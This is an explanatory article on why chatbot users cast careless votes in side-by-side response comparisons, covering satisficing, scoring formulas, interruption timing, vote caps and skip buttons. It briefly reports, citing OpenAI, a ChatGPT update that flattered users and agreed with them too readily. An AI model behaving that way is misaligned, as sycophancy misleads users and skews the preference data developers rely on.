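# Careless answers to side-by-side comparison prompts in chatbots

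## What the prompt asks of the user, and why users cut corners

A side-by-side prompt is a request to someone using a chatbot to choose between two responses to the same message. Chatbot makers count each choice as a vote, and they use the votes to compare models and can also train models on them. The method relies on users reading both responses and picking the one they think is better, but a user in the middle of a task often has good reasons not to.

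A programmer described one such prompt on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*. ChatGPT had answered a coding request with two versions side by side and asked which was better. Running both would have settled the question, but on this user's screen each response was one large button. Any attempt to select the text or press "Copy Code" counted as a vote, so the programmer had to vote before testing the code. Another forum member could copy the code normally in the same browser, so this was more likely a fault in the page than a design decision. Even with a working copy button, an honest vote requires testing both versions, and the programmer wanted only one working program.

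### The prompts in ChatGPT and Google AI Studio

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents that in May 2023, ChatGPT users who asked for a new response could rate it as better than the first, worse, or the same. The later side-by-side prompt appears without the user asking for a second response. One person in the programmer's thread had seen it only after giving a thumbs-down, and was surprised to get it after an ordinary message.

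Users have quoted the prompt in their complaints. In *Stupid Feature*, a forum thread from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, the prompt reads "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a thread from the GPT-4o period, the same question appears below "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." OpenAI may have changed the wording since. Both versions leave the user to decide what "prefer" means.

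Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's Gemini models, has a similar feature called Inline Preference Voting. According to Google's *Feedback* policy for the site, Google occasionally shows users two responses to their prompt and asks them to choose the one they prefer. Along with the vote, Google records the conversation, any uploaded files, both responses and details such as the model and its settings. Feedback is voluntary, and Google tells users not to give it on conversations with confidential or personal material, which keeps a fair amount of serious work out of the data if they comply.

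The companies have only partly disclosed what they do with the votes. Google says it uses Inline Preference Voting to learn which outputs users find most helpful. Its general terms for feedback also cover the development of "machine learning technologies", which could include training on the votes, but Google does not state there that it does this.

OpenAI has specified one use for side-by-side preferences, as one of the measures it looks at when it tries out a candidate model on a small number of users. It describes this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI also names user feedback as a training signal in that update, but the feedback was thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. On the help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI says it may train on a whole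 conversation once the user has given feedback on it, even if that user has opted out of training, but the example is again a thumbs rating. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI includes information from users among its sources but doesn't specifically mention comparison votes.

In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on side-by-side choices, which ChatGPT put to users millions of times a day. People involved in the training said OpenAI called the approach LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which relays the newspaper's reporting, says chief executive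 Sam Altman called for "better use of user signals". OpenAI itself has said that it uses the votes in evaluation, but the claim that it trained on them comes from the newspaper's unnamed, though apparently well-placed, sources.

### From votes to scores

The simplest summary of the votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which users chose one model's response over the other's. If model A won 600 of 1,000 votes against model B, its win rate is 60%.

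With many models this gets awkward, because each pair needs its own figure and some pairs rarely meet. The Bradley-Terry model gives every model a single score instead, and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(sA-sB)))

Here sA and sB are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.41. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The scores also give predictions for pairs that users never compared. For example, if A leads B by 0.41 and B leads C by 0.41, A should beat C about 69% of the time.

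Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a public leaderboard on this principle. According to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, the company periodically interrupts users of its chat application with a side-by-side comparison and uses their votes to calculate a Bradley-Terry score for each model.

A reward model, a neural network that scores a response to a message, applies the same formula to single responses. For each vote, training adjusts the network so that the formula gives a somewhat higher probability to the user's choice. The chatbot then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe this cycle with human raters and note what their labour costs, whereas votes from users are free.

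Each vote's effect on the gap between the two scores is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gave to the recorded choice. If the network scores one response 2 points above the other, a vote for the higher-scored response has a weight of 0.12, and a vote against it has a weight of 0.88. Giving the surprising vote more weight is right if the user knew something that the network's scores did not reflect, but the formula gives the same weight to a surprising vote from a user who clicked without reading.

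### Satisficing

Survey researchers dealt with careless answers long before chatbots existed. In *Survey Research*, a review of the field, Krosnick (1999) describes four widely accepted steps in answering a question well. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines that information into a judgment, and fits the judgment to one of the options offered.

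In a side-by-side prompt, the first step includes reading two responses and deciding what to base the preference on, such as accuracy or ease of reading. The second step differs most from the survey case. Users can remember what they wanted, including constraints they left out of the message, but they often cannot settle the deciding question from memory. They may have to check, for example, whether the code runs or whether a cited court case exists. Judgment then means weighing one merit against another, for example when one response is correct but rambling and the other is crisp but contains a doubtful figure. The last step is only a click, and is trivial unless the judgment was "neither".

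All of this is work, and much of it is useless to the person doing it. The economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for choosing an option that is good enough instead of working out the best one. This is a sensible way to use a chatbot for someone who wants a working answer, because they can stop at the first response that does the job. The user usually doesn't need to find out which response is better, even though the company wants to know.

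Krosnick borrowed the term "satisficing" from Simon and distinguished a weak form from a strong one. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps, but less thoroughly. A chatbot user might skim both responses, notice that one has a worked example, and choose it after briefly considering whether the example fits. In strong satisficing, people skip recall and judgment. They look for a cue in the question that suggests a defensible answer, and choose arbitrarily if they find none. Krosnick puts full effort and strong satisficing at opposite ends of a continuum, so a vote can fall anywhere between them.

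A vote is careless if the user hasn't compared the two responses enough for it to reflect a preference between them. Strong satisficing always produces careless votes, but weak satisficing may not. For example, a user who skims both responses and notices that one answers the wrong question has compared them enough to form a preference.

According to Krosnick, satisficing becomes more likely when the task is harder and when the respondent is less able or less motivated to do it well. Difficulty includes the effort of interpreting the question and handling the information, as well as distractions. Two long technical responses are hard to read, and the user's own unfinished task is always a distraction. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on learning from ordinary users' votes, uses a statistical model in which each user has a level of attentiveness that stays constant across prompts. Attentiveness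 here means how strongly the user's votes depend on the real difference between the responses. The paper's closing discussion suggests refining the model so that attentiveness drops for long, detailed responses but not when an answer is clearly right or wrong. That seems plausible, but the paper leaves it for later work.

Krosnick's definition of ability includes practice in thinking about the topic and having a judgment ready. Chatbot users often lack both, because people tend to ask chatbots about things they do not know. Someone who needs a clause in a lease explained will struggle to tell which of two explanations is right, and may have little to judge by except the writing. The same person could be an excellent judge of two drafts of an email to their sister.

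A respondent's motivation depends, among other things, on fatigue, how much the topic matters to them, and whether they believe their answers will have useful consequences. The old ChatGPT line about making ChatGPT better appealed to that last belief. The appeal is weak if the same question goes out millions of times a day, because a single vote changes almost nothing and any improvement comes in a later model.

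### A test of the three causes

Hamby and Taylor (2016), in *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, set out to test all three causes. They gave surveys to university students and to paid respondents from a survey website, half of whom held college degrees, and randomly assigned people to survey formats that presumably differed in difficulty. Task difficulty and motivation predicted satisficing, as the theory predicts. The researchers had expected ability to predict it too, but they list no such effect among their results. Ability may still be a cause, since Krosnick cites several earlier studies in which the order of the options swayed people with limited cognitive skills more than others. But the case for it is less settled than the list of three causes implies.

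Hamby and Taylor's other result matters to anyone who judges votes by their consistency. Satisficing in the first part of the study was associated with higher internal consistency in the second part, meaning that answers to questions about the same trait agreed more closely. It was also associated with better convergent validity (measures that should agree did) and worse discriminant validity (measures of different things agreed too closely). Careless answers made the data look more reliable, just as always voting for the longer response would make a user look consistent.

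### Where a chat differs from a survey

Users can satisfice on a side-by-side prompt even though it is a single question. Much of survey theory concerns people wearing out over a long questionnaire, but *Disentangling individual differences in cognitive response mechanisms for rating scale items* (2025) points out that people can also satisfice from the very beginning, for instance when they are unmotivated, get no reward, or receive questionnaires often. A heavy chatbot user can meet all of these conditions at once.

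Survey respondents have also agreed to take part, even if half-heartedly, and many get paid. Chatbot users came for something else, and voting only gets rid of the interruption. If they can ignore the prompt, their lack of motivation may even improve the data, since the least willing don't vote. But some unwilling users vote anyway. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, one ChatGPT user admits to skipping the choice or picking at random when short of time.

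However, the user wrote the message and wants the answer, so they may be more interested in what they are reading than most survey respondents are. People who are more interested do seem to answer more carefully. In studies reviewed in *Personality and Survey Satisficing* (2023), people with more interest in a survey's topic gave fewer "don't know" answers, and people more interested in politics took longer over political questions. These are correlations, and one result does not fit the pattern. Krosnick reports that in his 1988 study with Howard Schuman, the order of the options had no stronger effect on people who thought the topic unimportant or were unsure of their opinions than on other people.

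Counting on the user's interest is also a problem because users are interested in the answer, not the comparison. The same review describes a survey on which job applicants spent longer than people who already held the job, which the researchers attributed to the applicants' wish to make a good impression. A chatbot user is more like someone who already has the job, because the vote has no consequences for the user and either response may be good enough.

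Users may answer a comparison prompt more carefully because it appears while their need is still fresh. *The benefits of in situ reporting* (2026) describes an experiment in which public transit riders answered questions either during a trip or soon after it. The rate of speeding through the surveys was 39.8% during the trip and 47.3% afterwards, but the advantage was only marginal once the researchers adjusted for how many surveys each rider had already completed (an odds ratio of 0.65, p = 0.07). Giving the same answer to item after item was more common during the trip, 38.8% against 28.3%, but that gap disappeared with the same adjustment. Rush hour made no significant difference to the effect of timing on either behaviour. These results mildly support asking in the moment, though passengers often have spare time that someone debugging a program lacks.

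### Random, shortcut and close-call votes

Krosnick's strong satisficers look for a cue and choose arbitrarily if they find none. Careless votes fall into the same two groups. A shortcut vote follows an easily seen feature of the responses, such as position or length. A random vote is equally likely to go to either response. The same person can cast both kinds. Some votes that seem random may be shortcut votes, because a user who clicks "anything" may habitually click whichever response is nearest the thumb.

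Random votes pull a win rate towards 50% but favour neither model, so with enough data the better model still comes out ahead. Shortcut votes favour whichever model has more of the feature users go by, such as length, and collecting more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain. If users go by position and the product shuffles the positions, the shortcut votes spread evenly over the two models and act much like random ones. Shuffling doesn't correct for length, because a response is equally long on either side of the screen.

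Close-call votes are easy to confuse with random ones. In a close call, the user compares the responses carefully, finds them about equally good or equally bad, and is still prompted to choose one. The user who started the *Stupid Feature* thread had received two responses that were practically identical apart from a capital letter in the first word, and on other occasions two that were both wrong. Votes on such pairs will split roughly in half however attentive the voters are. That split accurately reflects the responses, whereas random votes may well hide a real difference. Discarding users because their votes look like coin flips risks throwing out careful people who happened to get close pairs, and close pairs should become more common as the models being compared become more alike.

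Suppose model A beats model B with 52% of the votes. Every user may have read carefully and the models may be nearly equal, so the choice between them hardly matters to users. But the same result could also occur if only one vote in ten is careful, careful users prefer A 70% of the time, and the other nine votes are random (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52%). In that case, A is clearly better, but the votes show only a small lead.

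## Choosing when to interrupt

The share of careful votes depends partly on when the prompt appears. A product can show the prompt as soon as two responses are ready, during a pause in the user's work, or later. The timing affects how much the prompt disrupts the user and which tasks end up in the data. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments on computer tasks, with some from surveys that people answer on their phones during the day.

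### What an interruption costs

An interrupted user has to switch to the prompt, deal with it, and then return to the main task. Researchers call the delay before the first action back on the main task the resumption lag. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, explain it with the memory-for-goals model, which Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton published in 2002. In this model, every goal in memory, such as "now change the date in the second paragraph", has a level of activation that rises with recent and frequent use, and people act on the most active goal. During an interruption, the suspended goal's activation decays, fast at first and then more slowly, and the lower it is, the longer the goal takes to retrieve. Rehearsing the goal slows the decay, but a demanding interruption leaves little attention for rehearsal.

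Monk and his co-authors tested the model on students who were programming a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the screen switched to a different task, following a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. After a switch back, the students took 1.55 seconds to make their next click, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when nobody interrupted them. A second experiment used interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds, and the average lags fitted this curve closely:

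lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 × ln(length of interruption in seconds)

The curve gives a resumption lag of 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58 seconds. It began to level off between 13 and 23 seconds. Comparing two long responses properly takes longer than that, so hurrying a user from 60 seconds to 30 would save those 30 seconds but only about an eighth of a second of resumption time.

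Besides causing these short lags, interruptions can make people resume at the wrong step. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a sequence of seven steps whose initials spelled UNRAVEL. Each step was a different two-way choice about characters on the screen. Now and then the students had to type a few characters before carrying on. When this took 4.4 seconds on average, they did the wrong step next 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. When it took 2.8 seconds, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. The effect was gone by the second step after an interruption. The students had lost their place in the sequence, but they were no worse at carrying out whichever step they picked.

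Dismissing a prompt can easily take 2.8 seconds, so even a user who ignores the question may lose their place. The risk is probably lower in most chats than it was for the students, because they had nothing on screen to show which step came next, whereas a chat keeps the earlier messages in view. Someone carrying out a chatbot's numbered instructions in another window is closer to the students' situation.

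People can also make up the lost time, but with more stress and effort. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people played a personnel manager with a full inbox while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. Not counting the interruptions, they finished a batch of emails in 20.3 minutes when the supervisor's questions concerned personnel matters and 20.6 when they concerned something else, compared with 22.8 minutes when no one interrupted them. Their emails were a word or two shorter but just as polite, with no more errors. However, their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and their ratings of frustration, time pressure and effort rose too. The researchers suggest that people speed up because they expect to lose time. If so, a company that only checks whether users still finish their tasks will miss much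 of the strain that interruptions cause.

The personnel questions were about as stressful as the unrelated ones, which gives little support to the idea that a side-by-side prompt is a mild interruption because it concerns the user's own request. However, the personnel questions only shared a topic with the emails, whereas a side-by-side prompt contains the answer the user is waiting for.

### Better and worse moments

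Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether the timing of an interruption alone makes a difference. They first showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one unit of activity ended and the next began. Sixteen other students then edited a document, summarised a video clip and searched for a publication. A full-screen pop-up interrupted them at a predicted good moment (for example, just after they corrected a spelling mistake), at a predicted bad one (in the middle of a correction), at random, or not at all. The pop-up showed the first paragraph of a news story and asked them to choose the best of three titles, a task quite similar to answering a side-by-side prompt.

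Annoyance was 56% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, and frustration was 49% higher. The students also rated the well-timed pop-up as more respectful of their work. Timing had no significant effect on how long the main task took or on the resumption lag, although the software only logged times to the nearest second. The comparison with random moments matters more for a chatbot company, because a product that ignores what its users are doing won't always interrupt them at the worst time. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at good ones, but with 16 people this difference wasn't statistically significant. Time pressure was also higher at random moments, and that difference was significant.

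*On the Need for Attention Aware Systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) compared interruptions during tasks with interruptions between them. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) reports that people interrupted by notifications in the middle of a task took up to 27% longer to complete it, made up to twice as many errors and felt up to twice as much anxiety. These figures are the upper ends of the ranges, so a typical poorly timed interruption may do less harm.

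The boundary between two units of activity is called a breakpoint. Iqbal and Bailey distinguish three sizes, and they report from their earlier experiments that interruptions cost less at larger breakpoints. Their examples come from programming, but each has a plausible counterpart in a chat:

| Breakpoint | Example in programming | Possible counterpart in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Leaving the program for a media player | Starting a conversation on an unrelated subject |
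| Medium | Moving to another file in the same project | Moving from one chapter of a report to the next |
| Fine | Stopping editing to compile and debug | Accepting a draft and asking for a shorter title |

### Does good timing improve the answer?

All these experiments measured harm to the main task or to the person's mood. A company collecting votes also needs to know whether people answer the interrupting question better at a good moment, which researchers have rarely studied. Of the studies reviewed in *Attention & Interruption Management for Systems Design*, 83.3% examined performance on the main task and 8.3% examined performance on the interrupting one. The few findings do not all support waiting for a good moment. The review cites work by McFarlane in which people could be most accurate on the interrupting task when it appeared immediately, rather than when they could choose the moment,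 particularly if their main task was fairly simple.

None of the ten measures in the experiment with the news titles recorded whether the students picked the right title, so it can't show whether bad timing made their answers less accurate. The students spent about as long on the pop-up at bad moments as at good ones, so there is no sign that bad timing made them rush. But the experimenters had told them to answer immediately and accurately, an instruction chatbot users don't get.

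The aeroplane task provides weak evidence that people may need a few seconds to settle into a new task. In the first experiment by Monk and colleagues, students followed the symbol less accurately during 3-second interruptions than during 13-second ones, probably because they had less time to settle into it. The second experiment found no such effect. If people do need this time, a vote cast within two or three seconds of the prompt's appearance is suspect both for that reason and because it leaves little time to read.

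More direct evidence comes from experience sampling, in which researchers send people short questionnaires several times a day as they go about their lives. *The Distracted Participant?* analyses such data from 293 young adults and 1,903 young people from the general population. The young adults found the questionnaires more disturbing when they were with other people than when they were alone, especially during a conversation. Their answers also showed signs of lower quality when they were with others, but the differences were small, and some patterns were reversed among adolescents at school. A chatbot company can reasonably expect better timing to annoy its users less, but it would have to test whether their votes also improve. Participants in these studies had also agreed to the questionnaires beforehand, which may have helped maintain the quality of their answers even at awkward moments.

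### Asking at once or waiting for a breakpoint

When a chatbot asks for a comparison immediately, the user's need is fresh, both responses are unread, and any message can supply a comparison. However, the comparison gets in the way of the answer. The prompt also can't use the time the user spends waiting, because it can't appear until both responses exist. That idle time could otherwise be a good moment to interrupt, since *Attention & Interruption Management for Systems Design* quotes a description of such moments that includes "a delayed system response".

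The product could instead show one response as usual, hold back the other, and ask for a comparison at the next breakpoint. By then the user may know whether the first response worked. But they will also have read it, perhaps used it, and built the rest of the conversation on it, so the comparison is no longer fair. Some users will leave before the next breakpoint.

A simpler compromise is to offer two responses only when a message appears to start a new task, most obviously the first message of a conversation. The user then has no half-finished exchange to lose track of. A study of website pop-ups by Moe, described in the same review, offers some support. Visitors were less inclined to leave the site when a pop-up appeared at the start than when they were absorbed in reading. The drawback is that the company can't compare how its models behave twenty messages into a conversation, when one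 of them may no longer follow an instruction from the beginning.

Finding later breakpoints requires guesswork. People who mark them by eye rely on cues such as the completion of an action, a change of pace or a change in what the person is working on. In a chat, these might correspond to a "thanks", a long pause or a new subject. Each can mislead. A user may write "thanks, now fix the second function" without pausing, and a ten-minute silence may mean that the user is testing the code and is deeper in the task than before. Iqbal and Bailey built Oasis, a program that holds notifications until it detects a breakpoint. Oasis detects coarse breakpoints from events across the whole computer, but a chatbot in a browser tab can normally detect only what happens in its own page. For example, it can detect that the user copied a response, but not where they pasted it.

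A new subject is probably the safest of these cues, because it doesn't depend on interpreting silence. It makes sense to set the detector to err on the side of missing breakpoints, since a miss only means fewer votes, while a false alarm interrupts someone in the middle of a task.

### Which conversations to leave alone

*Attention & Interruption Management for Systems Design* describes decision-making experiments by Speier and colleagues in which interruptions preserved or improved performance on simple tasks but made people less accurate on complex ones. Together with the UNRAVEL results, this suggests not showing comparison prompts during long debugging sessions or procedures that the user is carrying out step by step. A company would presumably also want to avoid them in conversations about a medical emergency or a personal crisis, where asking for a product comparison is callous regardless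 of its effect on the data. Some confidential work is already excluded if users follow instructions like Google's.

These exclusions can change the result even if every voter is careful. Suppose that 30% of messages to a chatbot belong to complex coding sessions, in which users prefer model A to model B 65% of the time, and that A wins 48% of the time on everything else. Over all messages, A's win rate is 53.1% (0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 48%). If the prompting rule mostly avoids coding sessions, so that only 10% of votes come from them, A's win rate drops to 49.7% and B appears slightly ahead.

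The company can correct for this by calculating a win rate for each type of task and weighting it by that type's share of actual use. This works only if each type has enough votes. With 50 votes from coding, the 65% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and with no votes there is no win rate to weight. For difficult but harmless tasks, it is therefore better to ask rarely than never. A small random sample of prompts outside breakpoints would also show how much the results at breakpoints differ from those at other times. These prompts will annoy some people, but without them the company can't tell how avoiding interruptions has affected its results.

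### How often to ask one person

Frequent prompts may wear people out, but response rates are not a reliable warning of this. In *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design*, Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues used the time people spent on each screen to identify careless answers, and examined how carelessness varied with the length and frequency of questionnaires. Their findings differed from those of earlier studies on missed questionnaires. CREATE, one of lead author Esther Ulitzsch's research centres, suggested in an announcement of a talk on the work that people use different strategies to reduce the burden of long questionnaires and of frequent ones. Some may skip questions, while others may answer them badly. A company that only tracks how many users respond could therefore miss a rise in careless votes.

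The obvious remedy is a cap on prompts per person. To see what it costs, take a chatbot with 1,000 users a week: 600 light users who send 5 messages each, 300 regular users who send 40, and 100 heavy users who send 200. A fifth of all messages come at a breakpoint, spread at random. The chatbot prompts at a quarter of these, so each message has a 5% chance of triggering a prompt, and for simplicity every prompt produces a vote. With a cap of one per week, a user who sends n messages can be expected to cast 1 − 0.95ⁿ votes, which is the chance that at least one message triggers a prompt. The expected totals are:

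| Users | Votes with no cap | At most two a week | At most one a week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 light | 150 | 149 | 136 |
| 300 regular | 600 | 442 | 261 |
| 100 heavy | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,750** | **791** | **497** |

Capping prompts at two per person per week loses 55% of the votes, and capping them at one loses 72%. Neither cap reduces the number of people who vote. Even with no cap, only about 497 people would receive a prompt, and the other 1,253 votes are repeat votes from the same week. The annoyance is even more concentrated among heavy users, who would each see ten prompts a week without a cap.

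Losing votes still makes the result less precise. A win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points with 1,750 independent votes and 4.4 with 497. If careless votes are random, a model's measured lead is proportional to the share of careful votes. To detect a difference between two models as reliably with 497 votes as with 1,750, that share would have to rise by a factor of 1.88, for example from 40% to 75%, which is a lot to expect from asking less often. The real loss is smaller than this calculation implies, because ten votes from one person partly repeat the same tastes and so provide less information about users in general than ten votes from ten people. If the careless votes are shortcut votes, the case for the cap is stronger still, since collecting more of them doesn't bring the result closer to the truth.

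The cap also reduces the influence of heavy users. In this example, they send 57% of the messages and cast 57% of the votes when there is no cap. A cap of one lowers their share of the votes to 20%. This helps if the company wants to know what its average user prefers. To learn which model does better on the average message, the company has to give heavy users' votes more weight.

A weekly cap can also concentrate heavy users' votes early in the week. At 5% per message, a heavy user gets the first prompt after about 20 messages on average, a tenth of the way through the week. If the cap is one prompt a week, the week starts on Monday and heavy users spread their messages evenly over seven days, about 77% of their votes will concern Monday's tasks. Lowering their chance per message would spread the votes out, but a few heavy users would then get no prompt that week.

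A cap of one or two comparison prompts per user per week seems a sensible starting point for a product with many users, because it can still collect enough votes by asking more people. A small product may not get enough votes under that cap. Either could randomly assign users to different caps for a few weeks and compare the quality of their votes, which would be a better guide to setting the cap than any of the studies on questionnaires.

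### Asking afterwards

The product can also wait to ask until the user has finished the task, perhaps at the start of the next visit. The main advantage is that a user who has run the code or sent the email can judge the response by what happened, whereas an immediate vote depends largely on how the response reads.

Asking later works well for rating a single response, but less well for a comparison. Unless the product showed both responses at the time, the user has tried only one and must now read the other for a problem that no longer exists, so motivation is likely to be low. The experiment with transit riders also mildly favoured asking in the moment. Asking later overrepresents users who come back, who are probably more satisfied than those who don't.

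Delayed questions are most useful as a check on a small share of immediate votes. The product shows both responses, records the vote, and a day later prompts the user to say whether the chosen response worked. If winning responses often fail, users are probably voting on appearance. Some products can avoid asking at all, such as code editors where accepting a suggestion counts as a vote.

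## Choosing the answer buttons, and votes cast to dismiss the prompt

Even at a good moment, some users will not want to compare two responses. If the prompt has no button for declining, clicking one of the responses may be the quickest way back to work, and the company then records a preference the user never had. Such a click is a dismissal vote, a careless vote cast to get rid of the prompt.

### What users do to make the prompt go away

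In *I like the way you had it before*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer describes immediately dismissing an earlier version of the prompt by clicking "1". The programmer thought GPT-4o's code was good enough in either response, and wanted the old prompt back or a setting to turn comparisons off. These clicks were shortcut votes, because they all went to the first response. If OpenAI had always put a new model's response first, they would all have counted in that model's favour.

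Other users leave the prompt without voting. The user who started *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* objects to testing the product for free and deletes the chat whenever the prompt appears. In *Stupid Feature*, a user asked ChatGPT to choose between things for them and received two responses with different choices. Being indecisive, the user reloaded the page and generated a new response, and once ran into the hourly message limit.

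These people, and the user who skips or picks at random when short of time, show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often. Users who complain on a forum are probably more annoyed than most, and someone who votes carefully has little reason to post about it. OpenAI could use its logs to count some attempts to avoid the prompt, such as chats deleted within a minute of it appearing. Dismissal votes are harder to count because they look like any other vote in the logs.

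Removing the skip button can raise a prompt's response rate while making its results worse. Suppose a chatbot shows 1,000 prompts. In 300 cases the user compares the responses carefully, and these users prefer model A 60% of the time. In the other 700 the user just wants to dismiss the prompt. If all 700 use a skip button, A's win rate is 60% with a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points, so A is clearly ahead. If there is no skip button and all 700 click an answer at random, the response rate rises from 30% to 100%, but A's win rate falls to 53% with a margin of 3.1 points, and the company can no longer rule out that the models are equal.

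Some users may dismiss the prompt by reflex. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary both made people less likely to consent. The researchers argue that software licence agreements have trained people to click through whatever blocks their way, and that the more a dialog resembles such an agreement, the more blindly people accept it.

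A side-by-side prompt could trigger the same habit if it blocks the conversation and highlights one button, even though it has no "accept" button. The experiment is a reason to make the prompt look unlike a licence agreement and to state plainly that voting is optional. These changes would probably reduce the number of votes. Most of the lost votes may be reflexive, but a study of consent can't confirm that. The skip button also has to be easy to reach. Website visitors refuse cookies far more often when they can do it in one click than when they first have to open a settings page.

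### Votes cast by accident

Some users vote without meaning to. The forum thread *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"* is about responses that were each one large button. One member who ran into this fault noticed that both responses stayed in the conversation after the vote, and that small arrows let the user switch between them. A programmer can therefore click either response just to get access to the code, test both, and continue from the one that works. The response the programmer continues from is then much better evidence of a preference than the click.

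Keyboards can cause similar accidents. Anthropic fixed a bug in the feedback survey of Claude Code, its coding assistant, in a release that *Claude Code v2.1.179 to v2.1.181 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) dates to 16 June 2026. According to the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.179*, the survey had been capturing a single-digit reply as a session rating when the user typed it right after Claude finished a turn. A single digit is a natural reply to a list of numbered options, so a user who typed "2" to pick the second plan could have rated the session without noticing. The survey rated one session rather than comparing answers, but a side-by-side prompt with 1 and 2 as keyboard shortcuts would be open to the same mistake, and the stray digit would count as a vote for one of the models.

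In *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, Ibrahim complained that ChatGPT asked for a comparison between two replies even when the first had failed to load, and suggested a button for reporting the error. It would be better still if the product detected the failure and withdrew the question.

Most accidents of this kind are easy to prevent. The product can put the voting buttons outside the response text, wait until both responses have loaded before accepting a vote, and offer an "undo" link for a few seconds afterwards.

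### Skipping before or after the responses appear

Showdown, the leaderboard run by Scale AI, lets users skip a comparison before they see either response. Those who go ahead get one response from the model they were already using and one from another model. Both load at the same time, and the application hides which model wrote which. The user then chooses "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad". After the vote, the application reveals the models' names and continues the conversation from the winning response, or from the current model's response if there was no winner. It encourages the user to switch to the winning model.

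Scale AI offers the skip before users see the responses, to reduce bias. If users saw the responses first, they might skip those that are long, difficult or hard to tell apart, and the remaining votes would come from an unrepresentative set.

Suppose model A answers half of all messages briefly and wins 40% of those comparisons against model B. It answers the other half at length and wins 70%, so its overall win rate is 55%. If a fifth of users skip before seeing either response, for reasons unrelated to their message, the win rate stays at 55%. But if users can skip only after seeing the responses, and they skip 10% of the comparisons where A's response is brief and 60% of those where it is long, A's win rate among the remaining votes drops to 49%. Model B then appears slightly ahead, even though every vote was careful.

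An early skip doesn't remove all selection bias. Users may skip more often when they are debugging than when they are planning a holiday, and the company then has to reweight the votes by type of task. Users also agree to the comparison without knowing how much they will have to read, so someone who gets two very long responses still wants a way to avoid comparing them. In Showdown, "both good" is probably the most tempting option, because it doesn't require a choice and the conversation continues with the current model's response.

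A second skip button, shown with the responses, would relieve that pressure but bring back the selection problem. It still seems worth having, because the company can log each of these skips with the two responses and see which comparisons it is losing. It has no such record of users who press "both good" only to leave.

### The survey dispute over "no opinion"

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer "no opinion" as an answer. Supporters argue that it keeps people without a view from inventing one. Critics argue that it encourages satisficing, since people who have a view, or could form one, can take the easy option instead.

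*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) tested these arguments with nine experiments in three household surveys. "No opinion" was chosen more often by people with little education and by people who put little effort into answering. It was also chosen more often late in the survey, and when people answered in secret instead of aloud. Leaving the option out made answers no less consistent over time and no less responsive to a deliberate change in the question. Consistency and responsiveness should have fallen if the option had mainly helped people who had no view, because without it those people would have invented answers. The researchers concluded that offering "no opinion" may not improve the data and may lose some real opinions.

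This result isn't a direct argument against a skip button in a chatbot. The people in those surveys had agreed to take part, and many could report a view on a public issue after a little thought. A chatbot user has no existing view on two responses that appeared a second ago. If the user doesn't want to read them, removing the skip button won't uncover a hidden preference and may just produce a vote cast to dismiss the prompt.

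The result is more relevant to a tie button. A user who has read both responses might choose "tie" when a little more effort would have revealed an error in one of them. A company could test for this by removing the tie button for a random group of users and including a few pairs in which one response is known to be worse. If users without the button choose the better response more often, and users with it call many of these pairs a tie, the button is preventing the company from recording real preferences.

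Some evidence favours offering an undecided option in comparison tasks. In *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021), crowd workers chose which of two images looked more like a third, and could answer "not sure". The researchers included this option because an earlier evaluation of image compression had found that it helped reduce stress and fatigue. They also cite work in audiology which concluded that forcing a choice might make paired comparisons less efficient. Fatigue matters less for a chatbot user who sees one comparison a week, but having to choose between two identical answers is still irritating.

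### Ties, "both good" and "both bad"

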